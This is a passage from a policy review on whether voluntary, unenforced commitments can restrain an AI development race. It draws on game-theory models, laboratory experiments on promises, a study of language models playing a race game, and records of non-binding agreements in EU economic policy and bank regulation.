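At s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, both developers are better off rushing. Above 78 percent, the danger is enough to make them careful. Between the two, they face a social dilemma. In long races, where income earned during the race matters more than the prize, safe developers do much better, and so do those that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

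The "innovation zone" below 33 percent doesn't account for harm to people outside the race, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff. Counting that harm would make haste look worse. They find the same zones when a disaster also hurts the other developers in the race.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper, adds pledges to the model. With its values and a 60 percent risk of disaster, two safe developers earn about 51 each per step, and two unsafe ones earn about 31 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 61 on average and the safe one earns less than 1. A developer would therefore gain about 10 per step by breaking an unenforced promise to be safe while the other developer stays safe.

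In the follow-up, developers can offer to commit to safety before the race, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. If a developer then breaks it, either its partner or an institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also takes some loss. Developers that refuse to pledge can skip safety procedures without punishment.

When the risk is low, developers that openly refuse to pledge come to dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers pledge, keep their word if the other side has also pledged, and punish any breach. They skip safety procedures when the other side refuses to pledge, so a rival gains no advantage over them by refusing. At higher risks, developers are safe without any pledge. Han and colleagues compare this system of pledges with punishing all unsafe conduct, which can suppress rushing even where the developers would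 benefit from it.

Joining is the only voluntary part of this model, and the paper calls the pledges binding agreements. The sanction is also severe. When punishment slows the cheat much more than the punisher, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer, while the punisher slows only to 0.7. When punishment reduces both speeds by the same amount, some pledge-breakers can survive. The result therefore supports letting developers choose whether to accept an enforceable commitment, but not relying on promises without sanctions.

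Real developers have no obvious way to slow a rival down by this much. Han and colleagues suggest damage to a cheat's public reputation as one possibility, but the damage would have to cancel out most of what the cheat gained by moving faster.

### When developers slow down on their own

Sanctions may be unnecessary if causing a disaster would hurt a developer badly enough. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) studies this possibility with two firms that care only about profit. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 whatever the firms do.

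A disaster can strike at any time while the more capable firm is above the threshold, but not otherwise. It would permanently end both firms' profits. The disaster rate may rise with that firm's distance above the threshold. Until a disaster strikes, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns exp(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β.

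In Fudenberg and Koh's "pacing profile", a firm that is behind always races. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up. Firms that are level with each other and with the threshold advance together at speed g. If they are level with each other but somewhat above the threshold, both pause. Neither firm has promised anything, and each bases its decision only on the two firms' current capabilities and the threshold, not on what the other did earlier.

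The danger of racing determines whether this is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its own strategy. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger as an effective hazard h, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual rate, which may rise.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no permanent pacing from the threshold |
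| h between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, racing is worthwhile even when both firms do it. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up (1 − g)α of growth by pacing, so pacing is worthwhile for it only at a higher hazard.

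In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The discount rate is 3 and h is 0.9. Relative to current profit, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace forever from the threshold and about 0.345 if both race forever. But if its rival always races, a leader gets 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by continuing to race. The firms face an assurance problem, and a promise could help them settle on pacing.

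Unenforced promises to pace are therefore most useful at intermediate levels of danger. Below the lower cutoff, either firm can gain by breaking a promise to always pace, however the other responds. Above the upper cutoff, pacing doesn't require a promise. The range between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows as firms lose more from each other's progress. Assurances from a rival can help because this competitive pressure makes it harder for a firm to slow down alone.

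The paper also shows that secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag, when the rival deploys its new models, a firm that secretly races can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the formulas imply that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. These units do not correspond to months or years, but the drop shows that an agreement can survive much less secrecy when the danger is only slightly above the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as the research group METR, could shorten the lag.

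The optimistic results depend heavily on the safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate without any effort by the firms. The danger disappears once the threshold catches up with them. If it is far behind, even firms following the pacing profile race forever, because waiting would take too long. The model also has only two firms and no point at which one of them wins permanently.

### A prize and a shared hazard

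*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) adds a prize. In the main version, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

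A catastrophe at any lab leaves every lab with nothing. Otherwise, each lab keeps a business worth B and has a chance of winning a commercial prize, which is larger the earlier it finishes relative to its rivals. Labs discount future money at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month.

Gan calculates how much a further month of delay would have to reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab would accept it. If one rule set the pace for all the labs, the answer would be r. Delay would cost them a month's discounting, but it would not change who wins. A lab choosing for itself counts only the part of the hazard that falls on it, which is 1/N with N labs, and it also fears losing the prize. It accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least

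Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, and κ measures how much a head start helps. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times as much as under the common rule. Gan calls the difference of 8 percentage points the racing wedge. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, and the hazard externality, the part of the danger that each lab imposes on the others, accounts for 0.5.

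The wedge has a large effect on the results. Labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months when they race, but spend 0.06 percent and take 69 months under the common rule.

| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75.0% |
| Labs race, but each must spend 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace and the others choose freely | 57% |
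| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with 25% spent on safety | 4.1% |

Removing the contest while keeping the hazard externality would cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent, about 91 percent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If the externality were removed first, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest would then account for only 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard also responds more strongly to the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

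None of these figures is a forecast. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research and chose κ to produce that result, so the size of the wedge does not measure how much real companies want to win. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent and the contest explains an average of 44 percent of the difference. The common rule is still much safer than racing in this case, but the prize no longer matters more than the externality.

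Gan also shows that open source could remove the wedge entirely. If every lab published its capability findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others. Because of this speedup, each lab would take into account all the hazard it added. The labs would then choose the same overall pace as under the common rule.

This result describes an ideal case. A delay in publication would restore some of the head start, and labs could keep their best research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and people who misuse what the labs publish, so it is a poor argument for releasing model weights, which can undo other developers' safeguards. The result does suggest that sharing findings could reduce the incentive to race if labs could share them only with one another.

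*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a voluntary broker that would arrange deals in which labs share computing power, data or research. Following the principle of a Pigouvian tax, the broker would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the faster progress that each deal causes. It would spend the money on alignment research to make development safer, rather than on paying labs to slow down.

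Labs would join if the broker's fee were lower than both their gain from the deal and the cost of arranging it themselves. They would have reason not to bypass the broker later if it could exclude them from future deals. However, the plan fails if too much of the research it funds also makes AI more capable, because more deals would then only speed up the race.

### Would the 2026 accord slow the race?

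Gan applies the model to the White House accord, which calls for internal controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Each lab would still require the same 8.3 percent reduction in hazard before accepting a month's delay, so the model predicts that the accord will not slow the race.

The accord could still make the race safer. If its audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by racing harder. Because safer development makes speed less dangerous, they would raise the share devoted to research from 50 to 75 percent, using all their remaining computing power.

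Gan adds that even a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. If only one lab kept the pledge, its two rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule.

The prediction that audits alone won't slow the race follows almost directly from the model's assumption that safety work, including audits, uses computing power but never delays a release. A real audit might take weeks, or find a problem that a company has to fix before it can launch. If the accord caused such delays, it could slow development even without terms about speed.

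The prediction about pledges depends on a different simplification, that each lab chooses one research share for the whole race. No lab can therefore speed up to punish a rival that breaks its pledge. Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the results. The model gives good reason to doubt a pledge that only one company keeps, but it cannot show whether several companies that watch each other closely could sustain a pledge.

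### Where the models disagree

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain a slower pace without enforcement, while Gan's labs cannot. The difference comes partly from developers' ability to respond to cheating and partly from what they compete for. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pulls ahead earns more as long as no disaster strikes, but its rival can keep developing and catch up if the leader pauses. Gan's labs compete for a prize that only one can win. As in the repeated game above, such a prize can defeat an agreement even when developers can respond to cheating.

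The models also reach different conclusions about transparency. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, public knowledge of capabilities usually increases the danger, because a team that learns a rival is close behind can only cut its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps firms slow down, because firms that see each other's progress can respond to a breach before it produces a large lead. Sharing capability information is therefore safer once developers have agreed on how they will respond to it. Without such an agreement, they may just use it to judge how hard they have to race.

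Warnings about AI risk may not always help promises to hold. Greater danger makes developers more cautious in most of these models, but Gan's model includes an exception. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main version, the chance of catastrophe at the original pace rises from 75 to 86 percent, yet the labs respond by raising their research share from 50 to 95 percent. In Gan's model, a powerful AI system is dangerous every month it is in use, so delay helps only if the labs learn enough in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh's firms never face this problem because the safety threshold keeps rising while they wait. A developer that believed AI was very dangerous but expected little from more safety research would have less reason to promise a delay, or to keep the promise.

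Adding developers usually raises the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, two labs devote 11 percent of their computing power to research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four devote 95 percent and face an 81 percent chance. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. But frontier developers know a good deal about one another from published test results and released models, so this exception gives little reassurance about an agreement that leaves out capable rivals.

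## Laboratory experiments with promises and races

Many people keep unenforced promises in social dilemmas that they play only once, even though game theory gives them no reason to. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the standard laboratory version of a social dilemma. Pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did, and it was worst at explaining why talking made them cooperate.

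### How much talking helps

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. The average effect was an increase of d = 1.01, where d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 percent of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages. Communication also had a stronger effect in larger groups.

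*The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) cites Sally and Balliet for an average increase in cooperation of 40 percentage points when people can meet and talk. To find out why, the researchers had pairs of people in Amsterdam play a social dilemma once. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 12 and the other got nothing, so a player always got 4 more by defecting, whatever the other did.

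| Contact before choosing | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Slightly above 21% |
| Two minutes of talk, no promises allowed | 43% |
| Two minutes of free talk | 77% |

Most players who could talk freely promised to cooperate, and most people kept their promises. According to He and colleagues, about 74 percent of the total increase in cooperation came from players getting a better idea of whether their partner would cooperate, and the other 26 percent from reluctance to break a promise. The first effect is so large because many people want to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. For them, the game is an assurance problem, even though defecting pays more money.

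A company's public commitment is more like a written message than a private conversation, so Balliet's smaller effect, the one for written messages, is the better guide. Rivals also learn less from an executive's sincerity than the players in Amsterdam learned from each other's, because the executive may leave before the company has to keep the promise, and investors who never promised anything may press for an early launch.

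### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether fear of a shared disaster could make people keep their promises. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that groups cooperated well when they knew how much they had to contribute to prevent a catastrophe. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made no difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much they had to contribute.

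In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then measured how much uncertainty it takes to cause this collapse. They assigned 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, to groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

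Players first proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither were binding. The players then chose their actual contributions, once and simultaneously. In one version of the game, they knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the other four, a computer drew the required number at random from a known range after they had contributed.

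The width of the range determines whether a player has a reason to contribute the last chip. Suppose the others have done their part and the group is one chip short of the top of the range. Buying a €1 chip costs the player €0.95 after its direct return. If the range is 10 chips wide, the purchase cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the purchase is worth only €0.75, so the player does better by keeping the money. The dividing line is a width of

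15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

The players face an assurance problem when the range is narrower than this and a social dilemma when it is wider. The group as a whole would still gain from the last chip, since all ten members benefit from the lower risk.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
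| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 version still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, the loss was almost inevitable, and only one of the 30 groups reduced its risk at all, by 7 percent.

The purpose of the pledges also changed as the range widened. In a questionnaire after the game, players with a known threshold or a narrow range mostly said they had pledged to signal what they would do, while those with wider ranges mostly said they had wanted to get others to contribute. Aumann's objection to cheap talk was that people have this second motive whatever they plan to do themselves. The experiment suggests that the motive does little harm when players also have a good reason to keep their word.

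In a one-time game, players cannot adjust to what the others actually contribute. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a ten-round version played by 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute up to $4 a round. If the group's contributions fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money. Players made non-binding pledges before the first and sixth rounds.

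Uncertainty still undermined cooperation when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, which didn't help much. Others learned that it was between $108 and $132. They contributed more and faced a lower risk of catastrophe, but the improvement was not statistically reliable. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which rich and poor players knew the threshold. Pledges greatly improved the chance of success in that experiment because rich players could signal that they would make up for what poor players couldn't afford.

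AI developers don't know at what level of capability a model would become catastrophically dangerous. Even if they agreed on an exact capability limit, a developer could go slightly over it and reasonably think that this small step was unlikely to cause a disaster, because the limit would not show where the danger begins. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would make a promise to stay within the limit easier to keep, but these experiments suggest that the tests would have to reduce the uncertainty a lot.

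The dividing line also depends on the size of the loss. If each player in the 2014 experiment had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the line would have been about 158 chips, and contributing would have made sense even in the widest range. A developer that expected a disaster to destroy the company might therefore hold back despite great uncertainty. No laboratory can impose losses on that scale, so the experiments show that uncertainty weakens promises better than they show how much uncertainty real developers could tolerate.

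### Pledges that others review

Under pledge and review, each party sets its own target, and the others examine both the target and whether the party meets it. The Paris climate agreement uses a version of this procedure. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (2016), Barrett and Dannenberg tested it on 195 students in groups of five.

Each player had five chips worth €0.10 and 15 worth €1. Again, every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Each additional chip reduced the chance of this loss by 2 percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips. Above 50 chips, contributing a €1 chip was worth €0.45 to the player and €2.25 to the group, which made the game a social dilemma. Each player would end with €24 if everyone contributed everything and €14.50 if nobody contributed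 anything.

The players set a group target, announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. In three versions of the game, they also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. Players gave the grades after the pledges in one version, between the two contribution stages in another and at the end in the third. The grades did not affect earnings.

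Without review, the average proposal for the group target was about 79 chips. Proposals were about 13 chips higher when players knew that the review grades would come right after the pledges or at the end. Pledges also rose, mainly because the targets were higher.

Contributions rose much less. Grading after the pledges or between the two stages had no statistically significant effect on contributions. With grading at the end, groups contributed 19 percent more than groups without grading, and their average risk of catastrophe was 62 percent instead of 84 percent. This difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.112), but with about ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

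The grades may help explain why timing matters. Players who graded one another right after the pledges had little else to judge, and they gave better grades to those who pledged more. Players who graded at the end gave better grades to those who contributed more and, for a given contribution, worse grades to those who had pledged more. Reviewers of AI companies' safety plans could likewise reward ambitious wording, while reviewers of the companies' past conduct would penalize exaggeration.

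Review also did little about free riders. Barrett and Dannenberg counted players as free riders if they contributed five chips or fewer in the first stage. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had one free rider in total, while the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer averaged 1.66 per group. When players saw someone holding back, they cut their own contributions in the second stage. Some groups contributed little even after pledging a lot.

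In a small industry, one developer that ignores an agreement could therefore do more damage than its own conduct directly causes. But the players in the experiment could respond to a free rider only by giving it bad grades or by contributing less themselves, which hurt everyone. AI developers could also respond in ways that mainly hurt the free rider, such as no longer sharing safety findings with it.

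### A race between two companies

Players in these experiments could not get ahead of the others by taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a race in which players could. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a technology company racing against one other participant. The players could not communicate, so the experiment shows how people race but does not test whether promises restrain them.

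In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

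Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of losing everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version. It applied only to a player who won or tied.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 each. Both would gain from an agreement to be safe, but a player who broke it by switching to Unsafe only in the ninth round would win outright and expect about 103 points. The uncertain ending makes the switch harder to time, but the temptation to break the agreement is still large compared with the temptations in the experiments on promises.

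Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but people chose it about 56 percent of the time in both versions. They also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10 percent version after seeing how people played the other two. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two. But about 69 percent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, and the difference in behavior was no longer significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics.

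The findings about rivalry are exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the registered predictions had failed. The clearest is that players tended to copy their opponents. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The link was weaker in a registered type of analysis that accounted for differences between pairs in their general tendency to choose Unsafe. In that analysis, when a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were only about a third higher if the opponent had chosen Unsafe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

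The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that all these results are associations and do not show that one choice caused the next.

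In the game, a player's Unsafe choices could never trigger a disaster for the opponent, so the game leaves out the main reason to coordinate AI safety. Sharing the risk could make Unsafe choices more or less common. Players who bore only part of the damage they caused would have more reason to be reckless, but matching an opponent's Unsafe choice would be less attractive if it added to a danger both already faced.

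### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and compared seven of them with the human players. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

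Groups with similar averages could still behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into 11 common patterns and found all 11 among people, while every Claude Opus 5 player followed one of two. The best predictor of a player's moves was the opponent's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

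In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50 percent) than when it was leading (63 percent).

A model's choices may not show that it understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoffs 17 percent of the time. Its behavior also depended on how the prompt described the game. When the story was about technology companies, it never chose Unsafe at any level of risk, but under some other stories with identical rules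 it did so about a third of the time.

All these results are exploratory, but they are a reason not to use language models as substitutes for companies in simulated AI races. A researcher could make the industry look cautious or reckless just by choosing a different model or story.

### From small stakes to large companies

The sums in these experiments were small. A player in Amsterdam who kept a promise gave up €4, and the prize in the AI race was £2. Someone who would give up a few euros to keep their word might not give up a large lead in a major industry. Sally found that the size of the stakes affected cooperation in the opposite direction from what self-interest would predict, but the experiments in that review studied individuals rather than companies with investors and competitors.

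Companies may also be able to achieve more than the experiments suggest. Most of the players who made promises were strangers who played the game for real only once, so they had no reputation to protect and no later round to punish cheating. AI companies deal with each other for years. But repetition alone may not be enough, since the ten rounds in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment didn't sustain cooperation when the threshold was very uncertain.

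Copying an opponent's last move can deter cheating in a repeated game. In the AI race, the players had no agreement to protect, so copying could simply lead one player to rush because the other did. An agreement that clearly defined a breach could help developers use copying as a deterrent.

However, players in the AI race saw every choice their opponent made, and those in the review experiment saw exactly how much each person contributed. Developers see much less of their rivals' testing, so they may miss a breach, or cut their own testing in response to one that never happened.

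## The record of non-binding agreements between governments

Governments have far more at stake than participants in laboratory games, and they have relied on non-binding agreements for decades. The results range from nearly perfect compliance to almost no visible effect, and each result has more than one possible explanation.

### Economic reform in the European Union

The open method of coordination is a procedure for aligning national policies in areas where European Union members don't want binding EU law. Governments agree on common guidelines and indicators. Each government then writes a national reform program and reports on its progress, and the other governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive, review the report. EU leaders introduced the name in 2000, when they adopted a ten-year strategy for growth and jobs in Lisbon, but they had coordinated economic and employment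 policy in similar ways since the 1990s.

European governments have reason to coordinate because their economies depend on one another, especially those that share the euro. In *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination*, a review for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies, Borrás and Radaelli (2010) cite an argument about interest rates by the economists Debrun and Pisani-Ferry. The European Central Bank sets one rate for the whole euro area, so it has little reason to respond when a single country makes its economy more productive. If many countries reform together, the bank can allow faster growth, which makes the reforms easier for all of them. Other policies that the method covers, such as adult education, have much weaker effects abroad.

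In 2005 the governments replaced about 100 guidelines with 24. Most were broad, such as making pension, social insurance and health care systems financially viable, socially adequate and accessible. Only one was a numerical target, an average employment rate of 70 percent by 2010. *Evaluation of the Integrated Guideline Package (IGP) for Growth and Jobs* (2008), an independent study for the European Commission, assessed the new system using interviews in 18 countries and case studies of reforms in 13.

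The evaluators found a small effect on reform plans in most countries, and much of it came from learning. About 70 percent of the people they interviewed said countries had learned from one another. In Estonia, politicians debated adult education in terms of the EU's indicator, the share of adults who had taken part in any learning in the previous four weeks. In an EU working group, Estonian officials also learned how Ireland used EU funds for adult education.

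Pressure from other governments achieved much less. The evaluators searched systematically for a recommendation that had unblocked a stalled reform and found none. In late 2006, for example, the Commission recommended that Slovenia give people more reason to retire later. The government prepared a reform but delayed it and cut it back, partly because a pensioners' party was in the governing coalition. Calls for reform under the EU's more binding rules on public finances were no more effective, so the lack of legal force cannot fully explain the failure.

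Recommendations were more useful to people who already wanted a reform. The Dutch government had decided to reduce paperwork for businesses, but its civil servants resisted the changes, so it used the European process to speed up the work. The evaluators concluded that this kind of support can accelerate a reform once domestic politics allows it, but is too weak to make a reform politically possible.

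They judged the system a success, but by a low standard that required only an incremental influence on reform plans in more than half of the countries. They acknowledged that the economist Iain Begg had applied a stricter test and doubted that the method changed what governments would have done anyway.

Borrás and Radaelli reached a mixed verdict on the method. Of the 52 academic articles they examined on it, 25 reported learning or the spread of information, 14 reported only cheap talk and eight reported that national policies had become more alike. Some articles reported more than one effect. These counts are weak evidence about the method itself because 29 of the articles contained no original data and very few used statistics.

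Borrás and Radaelli attribute part of the mixed record to a conflict between the method's two aims, encouraging governments to experiment and making their policies converge. Common targets and monitoring from above discouraged experiments, while the lack of a good response to governments that ignored the targets made convergence harder. They recommend choosing the procedure according to how well governments understand the problem and how much each country's policy affects the others. Where the aim is convergence, they want tighter reporting and independent evaluation of national reports. But governments have resisted stronger measures. When the Commission tried to make some research funding conditional on following a code for recruiting researchers, their objections led to a milder rule.

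Kröger (2009), in *The Open Method of Coordination*, describes other scholars who regard the method as symbolic politics because its agreements are vague and not binding. Two of them, Idema and Kelemen, argue that shaming works only if the Commission can detect breaches, is free to publicize them and has enough authority for governments to care. They think none of these conditions holds. Kröger also found no effect of the method on social policy in France and Germany. Few officials or other national actors knew about the national action plans, and the main policies in those plans had begun before the method existed.

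Even where policies changed in the recommended direction, the method may not have been the cause. Poland adopted the Dutch approach to measuring the burden of regulation, which EU guidelines encouraged, but the evaluators concluded that Polish officials had learned about it mainly through expert networks and direct contacts with other countries.

### Bank safety rules that cross borders

Financial supervisors face a more direct spillover, because lending can move to foreign banks when one country tightens its rules. Suppose Norway requires banks to fund more of their Norwegian loans with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. This makes lending more expensive for Norwegian banks. But according to *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, a Bank of England paper, a regulator can impose such capital rules only on banks headquartered in its country and on the subsidiaries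 of foreign banks. A foreign bank's local branch is not covered, so it can offer cheaper loans and win customers from Norwegian banks. Limits on mortgage size relative to home value shift less lending to foreign banks, because they usually apply to every mortgage sold in the country.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2012), in *Does Macro-Pru Leak?*, measured the leakage in the United Kingdom. When capital requirements rose, the banks that had to meet them lent less, but branches of foreign banks lent more and offset about a third of the reduction.

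In 2015, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, created a voluntary procedure to prevent such leaks. A national authority that tightens a rule can ask the ESRB to recommend that other countries match it. If the ESRB agrees, the other authorities usually have three months to apply the same rule, or the nearest equivalent, to their own banks' lending in the first authority's country. They can exempt banks that lend very little there.

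An authority that doesn't match the rule must explain why in public. This approach is called "comply or explain", though the ESRB uses the phrase "act or explain". Its recommendations are not legally binding, so an authority can decline to act, but the ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) notes that EU law obliges authorities to report what they have done about each recommendation.

Baptista, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Voluntary reciprocity of macroprudential measures*, reviewed the procedure's first ten years, including three official assessments of compliance.

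| Period | Result |
|---|---|
| First two years | 13 of 28 countries fully complied by matching measures; most of the others justified not doing so |
| July 2017 to June 2021 | 26 of 30 countries fully compliant, 4 largely compliant |
| July 2021 to June 2023 | All 30 countries fully compliant |

The score in the last period was perfect even though not every country matched every measure. The ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2024) indicates that 14 of the 30 countries matched at least one of the nine measures, while the other 16 matched none and gave adequate reasons. Countries usually decline because their banks do little business in the country that adopted the measure. The Bulgarian National Bank (2024), for example, declined to match measures from six countries because the lending in question was insignificant.

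A good overall grade can also hide a breach. Norway required banks to hold extra capital equal to 4.5 percent of their Norwegian lending, adjusted for risk, and other countries had until December 2022 to match this. Finland acted more than six months late, set its requirement at only 3.5 percent and gave its banks another year before the rule took effect. Finnish officials argued that the full requirement might overlap with another rule and be disproportionate. The assessors did not accept this as a reason for doing less and warned that Finland had created unequal conditions for banks in Norway. Finland still received an overall grade of "fully compliant" because it did well enough on the other parts of the assessment.

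Sweden matched the same Norwegian requirement on time, which suggests that the procedure does more than collect reasons for not complying from countries with nothing at stake. In a survey, the authorities considered it effective, although some complained of weak enforcement and many said they lacked the data to identify the relevant loans. However, these authorities run the procedure, and the compliance reports record what supervisors did, not how much less lending leaked across borders.

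The high compliance has explanations other than the duty to explain. Matching a measure is often a small burden, because it affects only a bank's lending in one foreign country. It can also benefit the country that does it, since a bank that exploits a gap in foreign rules may bring losses home. Supervisors already have the staff and routines for matching, because EU law makes it automatic for some other bank-safety rules. The ESRB has proposed extending automatic matching to more measures, which suggests it sees voluntary matching as useful but second best.

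### Pollution targets for the North Sea

Rivers carry sewage, farm runoff and industrial waste into the North Sea, and currents spread the pollution along other countries' coasts. Two binding treaties covered the problem, the Oslo Convention of 1972 on dumping at sea and the Paris Convention of 1974 on pollution from land. In the 1980s, environment ministers from the North Sea states also began to hold separate conferences. Their declarations had no legal force, but they set unusually clear numerical targets.

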